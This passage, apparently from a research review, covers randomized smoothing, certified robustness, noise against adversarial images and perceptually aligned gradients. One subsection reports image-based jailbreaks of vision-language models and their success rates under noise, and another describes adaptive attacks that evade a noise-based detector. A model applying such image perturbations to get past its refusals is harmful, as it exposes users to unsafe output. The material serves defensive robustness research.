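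Sampling lowers the certified radius further. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the probability of that class is at least 0.99993. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. With 100 copies, all assigned to the same class, the limit at the same σ is 0.375. Certified accuracy drops to zero beyond the limit because of the sample size, not necessarily because the classifier becomes vulnerable there.

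In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap by improving the certificate. A common shortcut treats all rival classes as one, which gives no certificate unless the leading class has a probability above 0.5. If the leading class has 0.45 and no rival has more than 0.05, the shortcut certifies nothing, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5. The full formula requires confidence intervals for many classes at once, which widens each interval, so Delattre and colleagues grouped the unlikely classes together. They also used limits on how fast the base network's output can change, since the outputs of noise-trained networks tend to change more slowly than in the theorem's worst case. Both steps raised the certified accuracy, but the better intervals alone did not fully explain the gap.

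The remaining distance could reflect weak attacks, pessimistic certificates or both, and nobody has determined how much each contributes. This also affects how to interpret the pictures, because a stronger attack, if one exists, may find perturbations that look different from the ones SmoothAdv finds.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues achieved 56% certified accuracy at a radius of 127/255 (about 0.5), compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. Certified accuracy rose from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. Both used the same certification procedure, so the gains came from better base networks.

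Even a radius of 3.5 is less than a tenth of the length Kaur and colleagues allowed for their recognisable perturbations, which was 40. A certificate provides no evidence about what the classifier will do at that length.

Later work has improved accuracy under heavy noise. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared methods that use an image-generating model to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. At σ = 1.0, the best of these reached about 70% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, against 44% for Cohen and colleagues at the same noise level. The newer systems also used a much stronger classifier, which scored 88.6% without smoothing, so the gain is not all due to the denoiser. Their best certified accuracies were 62.0% at σ = 1.0, 46.8% at σ = 1.5 and 32.0% at σ = 2.0. Those figures are for a radius of zero, meaning that the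 procedure could confirm a correct answer with some positive radius, however small, so they cannot be compared directly with the 56% at a radius of 0.5. Shpilevskiy and colleagues still describe smoothing as able to certify only against small attacks, and as reducing ordinary accuracy.

Much of the work in 2026 concerned the amount of computation smoothing requires. Cohen and colleagues had needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) measured standard smoothing with a ResNet base network, σ = 0.5 and only 2,000 noisy copies. This setup certified 56.1% of images as correct at a radius of 0.14. The percentage in the 2019 comparison is similar by coincidence, since the radius there was more than three times as large.

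Zargarbashi and colleagues then replaced most of the sampling with a faster test, which cut the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51. This test certified 56% of images, whether or not the network classified them correctly, against 70% for the full procedure. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it limits how often the test approves an answer that an attacker has changed over many future images, but any particular approval may be false.

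Other groups have tried different ways to reduce the computation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the class probabilities under noise and calibrates its predictions once, so that they yield radii that hold with high probability. Lin and colleagues calculate the effect of noise from a locally linear approximation of the network and report certification almost ten times faster. The original theorem doesn't need this approximation. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute pixel changes, they certified 85.0% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

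### Few samples at prediction time

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, point out that a deployed classifier differs from the ideal one in the theorem because it uses a limited number of noisy copies. Its answer varies from call to call near a decision boundary. Suppose there are two classes and the base network is right on 45% of noisy copies. The majority vote over unlimited copies is always wrong, but a vote over 100 copies is still right on about one call in six. An attacker who wants to succeed reliably must therefore push the image somewhat past the boundary.

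Maho and colleagues ran three attacks that use only the returned label, on 200 ImageNet photographs with up to 2,000 queries per image. The perturbations these attacks found were at least 30 times longer than the certified radii. Using fewer noisy copies made the attacks less effective, but it also makes certificates smaller. More noise gave little extra protection. A noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 had larger certificates than an ordinary network at σ = 0.15, yet the attacks needed perturbations of about the same size for both.

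The factor of 30 is an upper bound from attacks with little information, so shorter perturbations may exist. Maho and colleagues attribute the benefit of few samples to the fact that these attacks search for the exact position of the boundary, and random answers mislead the search. An attacker who knows the base network can average its gradients instead of searching for the boundary. The resizing defence was defeated, which is a reason not to rely on randomness that only confuses one type of attack.

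Using fewer samples also leaves more images without an answer. In Cohen and colleagues' tests at σ = 0.25, the classifier declined to answer on 12% of clean ImageNet photographs with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the classifier decline most of the time by moving an image almost to the boundary while staying inside the certified radius. This does not violate the theorem, because the ideal classifier's answer has not changed.

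### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even a valid certificate does not guarantee security. A certificate gives a distance around the received image within which the classifier's answer cannot change. It does not show whether that answer is correct or whether someone has already altered the image. Suppose an attacker moves a photograph a distance of 1.5, to a point where 90% of noisy copies receive the same wrong class. If σ = 0.5 and the remaining 10% all receive one other class, the wrong answer is certified within a radius of 0.64 around the altered image. Cullen and colleagues add that published certificates can help attackers, who learn which distances are too short to be worth searching. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

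If an attacker can change an image by a distance of at most r, the original lies within r of the image the classifier receives, because distance is symmetric. A certificate of radius r around the received image therefore guarantees that both images get the same answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe certificates as a rule for accepting the answer when the received image has a large enough certificate and declining otherwise. The rule works without detecting the attack.

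Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the certified distance. The disagreement is over whether a deployed system can assume attackers will do so. The defender never sees the original image, so cannot measure how far it has moved, and an attacker may rotate the image or make another change that an ℓ2 limit describes badly. In the example above, the attacker moved the image further than 0.64.

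## What happens when noise is added to a finished adversarial image

Whether an adversarial image keeps its wrong label after noise is added depends on the shape of the region of images that the model gives that label. The simplest case is a linear model, whose class boundary is flat.

### Noise against a flat boundary

In a linear model with gradient g, an attacker who moves the image a distance ε along g changes the score by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the image's d values has length about σ√d, but it changes the score by a random amount that averages zero and is typically about σ‖g‖ in size. Noise as long as the attack moves the score only about 1/√d as far, or 1/388 as far on a 224 by 224 colour image, because nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't affect the score.

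For the same reason, noise should rarely undo a strong attack on this model. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker has pushed the image a distance m past the boundary. Noise brings it back only if it moves the image at least m in the opposite direction, which happens with probability Φ(−m/σ).

| Distance past the boundary | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31% | 46% | 49% |
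| 0.1 | below 0.0001% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.5 | practically 0 | below 0.0001% | 16% |

In a two-class problem with a flat boundary near the adversarial image, the probability that the model classifies a noisy copy correctly stays below 50%, however much noise is added. A majority vote over many noisy copies would therefore keep the wrong answer. If noise restores the right answer on most copies, the boundary near the image can't be flat.

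Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d factor also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also showed that the factor falls to √(d/m) when an attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only about 10 times the minimum length. In tests on four networks, with m between 1% and 100% of d, the average perturbation lengths were within 10% of this prediction. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the √d scaling for Gaussian noise on linear classifiers and found that the bounds also predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

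Fawzi and colleagues also restricted an attacker to perturbations made by combining the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The attacker still found an imperceptible perturbation that changed the network's answer to "pineapple". The perturbation is made of words because the experimenters allowed nothing else, so it isn't evidence that the network associates those words with pineapples.

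### Why noise can still undo an attack

One reason noise can undo an adversarial perturbation is that the optimiser may stop just past the decision boundary. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show a CIFAR-10 image that the network classified correctly with 99.9995% probability. PGD found an error 0.12 away, where the wrong class had a probability of only 61.4%. Moving another 0.07 in the same direction raised that probability to 99%. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation will tend to stop at a point like the first one. From there, noise would often push the image back across the boundary, even on a linear model.

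But many attacks push the image farther past the boundary. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) used PGD with a fixed size limit on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones, with average distances of 0.37 and 0.27. The paper also mapped the network's scores around the adversarial images. The correct class scored low within a cone around the direction of attack and higher on both sides of it, and noise moves the image sideways, out of the cone.

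Even slight curvature can matter because noise moves the image in many directions at once. Suppose the wrong class leads by a margin of 5, and moving a distance r in any direction reduces this margin by 0.005r². A move of length 1 reduces the margin by only 0.005. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39 on a 224 by 224 image and reduces the margin by about 7.5, which undoes the attack. In a linear model, the gains and losses from different noisy copies cancel, but here every copy reduces the margin.

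An optimiser tends to end up at points like this. In the earlier ripple example, f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x), an attacker who starts at 0 and may move at most 0.02 does best at about 0.018, where f is 0.067. Most of that value comes from the ripple. Adding noise with σ = 0.02 at that point reduces the average of f to 0.024, so the attacker loses nearly two thirds of the gain.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar argument as a conjecture. If the attacker's loss is bowl-shaped around the finished image, adding noise raises the loss on average. The loss would have this shape near a true minimum, but PGD often ends at the edge of the allowed region, where the loss may still slope downwards and need not form a bowl.

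Noise also weakens an attack more easily than it reverses one. In tests by Roth and colleagues, small and moderate noise raised the correct class's probability faster than that of any other alternative to the wrong answer, but on average the correct class never became the most probable.

### Tests on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Attackers can perturb the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, which is known as a jailbreak.

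Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, measured how often such an attack succeeds at different noise levels. They paired harmful requests with one adversarial image and ran the model ten times per request, nine times with noise and once without. They grouped the answers by meaning and returned one from the larger group. The attack succeeded on 58.8% of requests with no defence, 30.9% at σ = 0.10 and 25.8% at σ = 0.30. More noise, up to σ = 0.50, did not consistently reduce the success rate.

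These figures measure the outcome of a vote, which can exaggerate the effect of noise on a single copy. If noise cut the chance of a harmful answer from 60% to 40% on each of ten independent runs, the chance of six or more harmful answers would fall from 63% to 17%. The attacker also did not try to make the image withstand noise.

In another test, noise made almost no difference. *FORCE* (2025) describes an attack designed to transfer between models. It succeeded 64% of the time without noise, and 66%, 64% and 63% of the time with Gaussian noise of strength 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 (about 0.03 to 0.13). An attack built for transfer can't rely too heavily on the quirks of one model, which may make it less sensitive to noise. The attack also used about 40 queries on average, so it may have had several chances to succeed.

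Whether an attack survives also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested an attack that succeeded on 92% of unaltered inputs. It still succeeded relatively often under mild noise (σ of 0.01 and 0.02), but rarely after blur or JPEG compression. Blur removes fine patterns directly, while mild noise is added on top of them and leaves them in place.

Noise can also make a vision-language model less safe without any attack. Wang and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 a clean image with prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, and 34.8% of its answers were toxic. Adding noise to the clean image raised that share to 44.1% at σ = 0.12 and 46.3% at σ = 0.20. Four newer models also became less safe, by 3 to 12 percentage points at σ = 0.27.

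The rate of harmful answers to a noisy adversarial image therefore depends on both how much the noise weakens the attack and how the noise affects the model directly. Separating these effects requires a comparison with clean images at the same noise level. Wang and colleagues made such a comparison, but they treated the adversarial images with a denoiser as well as noise. Before treatment, between 54% and 67% of answers to these images were toxic, depending on the size of the perturbation. After treatment, about 45% were, which is close to the rate for a clean image with noise and well above the rate for a clean image without it.

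In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) label each answer as harmful or harmless and certify the majority label, as with a smoothed image classifier. For one of the four prompts they plot, most answers were harmful even at σ = 0.5, so they could not certify a refusal.

### Errors in noise and the nearest adversarial example

Noise can also provide information about a model before anyone attacks it. Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. Suppose the images that a network gets wrong fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the network errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

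distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.23. The noise has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 on an ImageNet one. A network can therefore classify 99% of very noisy ImageNet photographs correctly and still misclassify an image nearly 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

The certified radius for the same numbers is also 0.23, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, while Ford and colleagues use the formula to predict where the network itself misclassifies.

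To test the prediction, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the half-space line, for both ordinary and noise-trained networks. For the CIFAR-10 image described above, an error rate of about 1.7% at σ = 0.05 predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 away, and PGD found one at 0.12. The formula also shows how hard it is to remove nearby errors by improving accuracy in noise. A network would have to make fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ noisy copies at σ = 0.6 to push the nearest error beyond a distance of 5.

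Part of the argument needs no assumption about the decision boundary. For any model, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The bound doesn't cover the clean image, which may be closer to an error or farther from one.

The half-space assumption can fail in either direction. For a photograph of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". Under the assumption, that rate puts the nearest poodle error 0.246 away. PGD found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If the indri errors filled a half-space, about 38% of the noisy copies would fall in it. But a small pocket of errors could lie just as close and barely affect accuracy in noise.

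A network can also resist small perturbations but do badly in noise. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network on adversarial images. Ford and colleagues found that at σ = 0.3 this network classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round pixels towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on adversarial images departed furthest from the half-space line, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

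In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an image task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere. This suggests that a network's ordinary and adversarial errors can have different causes, though it doesn't contradict the link between adversarial errors and errors in noise.

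Accuracy in noise is still useful for checking a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared to work because of gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Detecting adversarial images with noise

Roth and colleagues built a detector that runs the network on noisy copies of an image and measures how much each other class's score gains, on average, relative to the predicted class's. In a linear model the average gain is zero for every image, so the detector relies entirely on curvature. It flags the image if any gain is unusually large compared with those typical of clean images. The class with the most unusual gain also serves as a guess at the correct class.

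The detector caught 99.6% to 99.9% of PGD adversarial images on five ImageNet networks and 93.8% to 99.1% on three CIFAR-10 networks. It wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of clean images. Roth and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack on the CIFAR-10 networks that averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies at each step. Detection fell to between 71% and 81%.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test by running PGD with a custom objective. They attributed the flaws to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) explains that the test assumes noise partly undoes the perturbation. Attackers who know this can look for a perturbation that breaks the assumption.

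### The optimiser and the model

The adaptive attack also helps separate the optimiser's contribution from the model's. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 2.6% and the adaptive attack reduced it to 2.8%, but the detector caught 99.1% of the ordinary PGD images and 71.4% of the adaptive ones. The network was therefore vulnerable to both kinds of image, and the attacker's objective determined which kind the optimiser found.

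If noise undoes an attack, the attack's success depended on the precise point the optimiser found. We also learn something about the model near that point, especially if most noisy copies return to the correct class, because that cannot happen with a flat boundary between two classes. The model may still be unsafe, since an attack with a different objective may find a perturbation that survives the noise.

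An adversarial image that stays misclassified under noise is stronger evidence about the model. If 90% of noisy copies keep the wrong label, the model assigns that label to most of the region around the image at that noise level, however the attacker found the image. But the region need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. If a linear model's weights look like static, a large enough perturbation with the same pattern would survive noise just as well.

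## Why networks trained on noisy images have recognisable gradients

A linear model's gradient is its weight pattern, so if the weights look like static, averaging cannot make the gradient recognisable. Because training sets the weights, noise a developer adds to the training images could do more to make perturbations recognisable than noise an attacker adds later.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

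Earlier researchers had noticed that following an adversarially trained network's gradients towards a target class made a photograph resemble that class. Kaur and colleagues looked for the same effect in smoothed classifiers to find out whether it was peculiar to adversarial training. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Kaur and colleagues with coining the term perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients that, when followed, add features people associate with the target class. Other researchers use the term for any gradient map that highlights the relevant parts of an image.

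The base network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5), but not adversarially trained. For each starting photograph, Kaur and colleagues picked a random target class and ran PGD for 300 steps of length 0.7, with 20 noisy copies per step and an ℓ2 limit of 40. The resulting images contained coherent features of the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network. They had used longer steps of 2.8 for the ordinary network, whose images showed only grain.

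They also generated images by starting from a blurry random image with the same average colours and correlations as the target class, then following the gradient. The results looked like members of the class but often lacked overall coherence. One image of a solar dish, for example, showed several overlapping dishes.

At a noise level of σ = 1.0, the attack tended to draw a single object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class around the image. A base network trained with SmoothAdv produced images of about the same visual quality as one trained with noise alone.

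Kaur and colleagues judged all these images by eye and chose the attack's objective the same way. They maximised the target class's average logit, its raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The images resembled the target class more than those produced with the more obvious objective, the cross-entropy loss of the smoothed classifier's own score. The average logit counts every noisy copy equally, while the cross-entropy loss gives more weight to copies already classified as the target. Choosing the more recognisable result is reasonable for showing that such images exist, but it means the published pictures are not a neutral sample of the classifier's adversarial perturbations.

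### Training noise and averaging noise

Kaur and colleagues changed both the training and the averaging when they compared ordinary and smoothed networks, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Their comparison of noise levels has the same limitation, because changing σ affected both.

One of their checks seems to separate the effect of training on noisy images from the effect of averaging. They repeated the attack with 1, 5, 20, 25, 50 and 75 noisy copies per step. Using more than 20 made little difference, and even a single copy gave recognisable images that were only slightly less developed (a terrier had fewer ears). Training therefore probably matters more than averaging.

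However, an attack with one copy per step still averages over noise. With steps of length 0.7, it takes at least 58 steps to travel a distance of 40. If the attacker draws fresh noise each time, the finished perturbation combines gradients from dozens or hundreds of noisy copies. Each gradient also comes from a noisy image rather than the original photograph. A cleaner test would attack the noise-trained network without added noise, and the opposite test would average an ordinary network's gradients at σ = 0.5. Kaur and colleagues report neither. In the earlier SmoothGrad experiments, noise training sharpened gradient maps separately from averaging, which is a hint that training matters by itself.

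### The gradient of an ideal classifier

Probability theory predicts what the gradient should look like if noise training works perfectly. Let z = x + δ be a noisy version of a clean image x. An ideal classifier of noisy images returns p(c | z), the true probability that the clean image behind z belongs to class c. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c | z) = log p(z | c) + log p(c) − log p(z).

The middle term is how common the class is, which does not depend on z, so it disappears when we take the gradient:

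∇ log p(c | z) = ∇ log p(z | c) − ∇ log p(z).

Tweedie's formula gives both terms on the right. The density of noisy images is the density of clean images blurred by the noise,

p(z) = ∫ p(x) φ_σ(z − x) dx.

Differentiating φ_σ(z − x) with respect to z multiplies it by (x − z)/σ². Dividing the result by p(z) turns the integral into an average over all the clean images that could have produced z, weighted by how probable each one is:

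∇ log p(z) = ( E[x | z] − z ) / σ².

Here E[x | z] is the best reconstruction of the clean image, in the sense of having the smallest mean squared error. The same formula holds within a single class, with E[x | z, c] as the best reconstruction for someone who knows the class. Subtracting one from the other cancels z and leaves

∇ log p(c | z) = ( E[x | z, c] − E[x | z] ) / σ².

*Classification-Denoising Networks* (Thiry and Guth, 2024) describes the gradient as a scaled difference between the outputs of two denoisers. For the class "tiger", one denoiser reconstructs the noisy picture given the label "tiger", and the other reconstructs it without a label. The difference is made of image content, which might include stripes, ears or a whole animal, so people have a good chance of recognising it.

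The formula also suggests why the noise level affected Kaur and colleagues' results. Under light noise, the layout of the picture is still visible, so knowing the class changes only local details of the reconstruction. This fits the scattered features they found at σ = 0.25. Heavy noise hides most of the layout, so the class can change the reconstruction of the whole scene, which fits the single objects at σ = 1.0.

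Thiry and Guth trained one network to both classify and denoise CIFAR-10 images. At a noise level of about 0.2, its reconstructions with and without the class looked almost identical, and they had to magnify the difference 500 times to display it. As σ approaches zero, so do the difference and the number the formula divides it by, which they point out can make the gradient on clean images unstable.

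### Two templates

Suppose there are only two classes, equally common, and each consists of a single image. Class A is always the picture a, perhaps a shark in the sea, and class B is always b, the same sea without the shark. If p is the probability of A given the noisy image, the best reconstruction without the class is pa + (1 − p)b. With class A given, it is simply a. The gradient for class A is therefore

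(1 − p)(a − b)/σ².

At every noisy image and every noise level, this gradient is a multiple of a − b, which is a picture of the shark against a blank background. The ideal classifier's logits are linear in z, up to a term shared by both classes, so averaging over noise would not change the direction of the gradient that separates the classes. The shark therefore appears in the gradient entirely because of training on noisy images.

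A classifier trained on the two clean pictures can separate them without using the shark's full shape. Suppose a − b has length 3, and compare two linear classifiers whose boundaries both pass midway between the pictures. The first has weights a − b. The second has weights that are mostly static, and the cosine of their angle with a − b is 0.1. Both classify the clean pictures correctly. With noise of σ = 0.5, the first is wrong on 0.13% of noisy copies and the second on 38%, so training on noisy copies strongly favours the first.

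The effect of noise training depends on the size of the noise relative to the difference between the classes. If a and b were 100 apart, both classifiers would make practically no errors at σ = 0.5, and noise training would have little effect on the static. Noise training mainly removes static from the weights that separate classes the noise makes hard to tell apart.

### Noise training as a penalty on the gradient

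The same conclusion follows from the loss. Consider a linear model trained to predict a number y from noisy images by minimising squared error. Averaged over the noise, the error is

E[ (w·(x + δ) − y)² ] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

The first term is the error on the clean image. The second is σ² times the squared length of w, which is the model's gradient. Training on noise is therefore exactly the same as training on clean images with a penalty on large gradients.

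The penalty shrinks some patterns in the weights more than others. If we describe the training images as combinations of patterns that vary independently, noise training multiplies the model's weight on each pattern by s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the standard deviation of the images along that pattern.

| How much the training images vary along the pattern (s) | Weight kept at σ = 0.02 | Weight kept at σ = 0.1 | Weight kept at σ = 0.5 |
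|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 96% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 20% | 1% |

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so photographs vary a lot along broad, smooth patterns and very little along fine grain. An ordinary linear model can keep large weights on fine grain if it helps the model even slightly. Training with noise at σ = 0.5 almost eliminates those weights and leaves the weights on broad patterns nearly intact.

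For networks that are not linear, the equivalence is approximate and needs small noise. To a first approximation, the noise adds σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of the loss. For a ReLU network with two classes and cross-entropy loss, away from the kinks, this extra term is

(σ²/2) p(1 − p) ‖∇m‖²,

where m is the difference between the two logits and p is the probability of one of the classes. This is again a penalty on the gradient, but it is about 25 times stronger for an image the network is unsure about (p = 0.5) than for one it classifies with 99% confidence.

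*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) writes the extra term differently, as the overlap between the classifier's gradient and the gradient of the log density of images in the class. The paper tentatively suggests that this term may explain why smoothed classifiers have meaningful gradients. But training reduces the loss and therefore this overlap, so the term pushes the classifier's gradient in the opposite direction from the density's. The penalty on steepness is a simpler explanation for why static disappears. Neither version of the term is reliable when the noise is as large as σ = 0.5.

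### The data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues give one geometric account of noise training, gradient penalties and adversarial training. They assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Small moves along the surface turn one plausible image into another, for example by shifting the light or turning a head. Moves off the surface add things that natural images don't contain, such as static.

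One can split both gradients and noise into a part along the surface and a part off it, called the off-manifold part. A model has relative off-manifold robustness if the off-manifold part of the noise causes only a small share of the total change in its output. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small noise, this share equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length.

For small noise δ, the output changes by about ∇f·δ, and the mean square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, the mean square is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second by the first cancels σ², so the off-manifold share of the mean squared change equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. For example, if the gradient has a part of length 4 along the surface and a part of length 3 off it, both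 shares are 9/25, or 36%. At larger noise levels, the result also depends on how sharply the surface curves.

Training on noise penalises steepness in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the off-manifold part shrinks first because the model needs some steepness along the surface to tell the classes apart, while steepness off the surface incurs the same penalty without helping to classify the training images. They note that in a linear model with a penalty on its weights, the weights end up as a weighted sum of the training images, so they contain nothing outside the space those images span. That restriction alone would not remove static from a linear model trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet has more training photographs than pixel values per photograph, and weighted sums of them can produce any pattern. The unequal shrinkage in the table would still apply.

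A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight irrelevant things, such as the grass behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. The variations of the signal form the signal manifold. They prove that the ideal classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold. This is because, if the background is unrelated to the class and the object, knowing the class does not change the background's reconstruction, so it cancels in the difference between denoisers.

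From this they hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. To test part of this idea, they added the letter "A" above or below handwritten digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. They did not run this test on a noise-trained network.

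### Alignment peaks at moderate robustness

On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a gradient penalty, with adversarial training, and with a method they call randomized smoothing. This last method is a form of noise training, because its loss is ordinary cross-entropy on images with Gaussian noise. They varied the strength of each method and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

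To find the on-manifold directions, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. Changing those numbers slightly gave 128 directions in which an image could plausibly vary, out of 3,072 possible directions.

Nobody has the ideal classifier to compare the networks' gradients with, so they used the score, which is the gradient of the log density of images. They used Tweedie's formula with σ = 0.5 to get the score from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They then measured how similar each network's gradient was to the score with LPIPS, a metric that compares another trained network's responses to two pictures and matches human judgements of similarity well.

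All three training methods followed the same course.

1. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, and their gradients did not resemble the score.
2. At moderate strength, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. The gradients became more similar to the score, and the similarity peaked in this range.
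3. At high strength, sensitivity to on-manifold noise fell as well. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar to the score again.

The description of these measurements does not include averaging gradients over noise. The results for noise-trained networks are therefore the best evidence here that noise training can align gradients without an attacker's averaging. They also show that more noise does not always improve alignment, because a network trained on too much noise stops responding to the differences between images.

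The score is an imperfect stand-in for the ideal classifier's gradient, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares one reconstruction with the noisy image, whereas the gradient compares two reconstructions. In the main CIFAR-10 test, they added up the gradients for all ten classes and compared the sum with a score that ignored class. A version that used the predicted class gave similar results. In both versions, a high similarity means that the gradient resembles the structure of the input photograph. Kaur and colleagues set a stricter criterion, that an attacker who follows the gradient should make the image look like a different class.

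Srinivas and colleagues also state that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. In datasets with many varied classes, images may not divide into signal and distractor, because almost any background gives some information about the class. Even the ideal classifier's gradient would then highlight the entire image. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, may well be such a dataset. Srinivas and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks on ImageNet.

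### How trained networks fall short of the ideal

Classifier guidance, a method used in some image generators, is a practical test of noise-trained gradients. A diffusion model removes noise step by step while the gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images steers it towards a chosen class. If that classifier were ideal, its gradient would be exactly the one derived above.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) compared two such classifiers on ImageNet. Both had the same design and were trained on noisy images, but the second was also trained on adversarial perturbations of those images, with lengths of up to 0.5. The first classifier's gradients showed the object less clearly and contained more static. Kawar, Ganz and Elad also used each classifier to push photographs towards a target class, with seven steps and a distance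 limit of 100. The second classifier produced images that looked more like the target class.

Noise training by itself therefore doesn't guarantee a clearly recognisable gradient. But this test put the first classifier at a disadvantage. Guidance classifiers also receive the noise level as an input, and for these photographs that input indicated a clean image, so the first classifier could have handled them much as an ordinary network would. The cleaner gradients had a modest practical benefit. In a survey with 5,018 answers about pairs of generated images, people preferred the second classifier's image 40.4% of the time and the first's 32.4%.

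To explain the result, Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without changing its cross-entropy loss or accuracy, and they extend it to training on noisy images. In the simplest case, adding the same function of the image to every logit adds the same pattern to every logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kaur and colleagues made their images by following the gradient of a single logit, so part of what appears in them could, in principle, be a pattern shared by all classes that has no effect on the classifier's answer.

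Training constrains the gradients of the log probabilities more tightly, because with unlimited noisy images only the ideal classifier minimises the loss. But real training stops slightly short of the minimum, and even a small error in the probabilities, like the ripple in the earlier example, can change the gradients a lot.

Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, trained a classifier on noisy points from two interlocking crescents, a toy problem where they could calculate the ideal gradient exactly. As training went on, the classifier's loss fell but the error in its gradients rose. Adding a term to the loss that matched the gradients directly cut the average error from about 0.19 to 0.05. They measured the error evenly across the plot, including areas with few training points, so the classifier's gradients may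 have been more accurate where the data were dense.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested a network that, during adversarial training, also learned to match the internal features of a classifier trained on lightly noisy images, with a noise level of 0.1. The network became more sensitive to medium and fine patterns in the image, and less robust. Matching the features of a diffusion model at the same noise level made it less sensitive to those patterns. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns the gradients of the network that learned to match the features, but it suggests that learning to classify lightly noisy images does not teach the same features as learning to denoise them.

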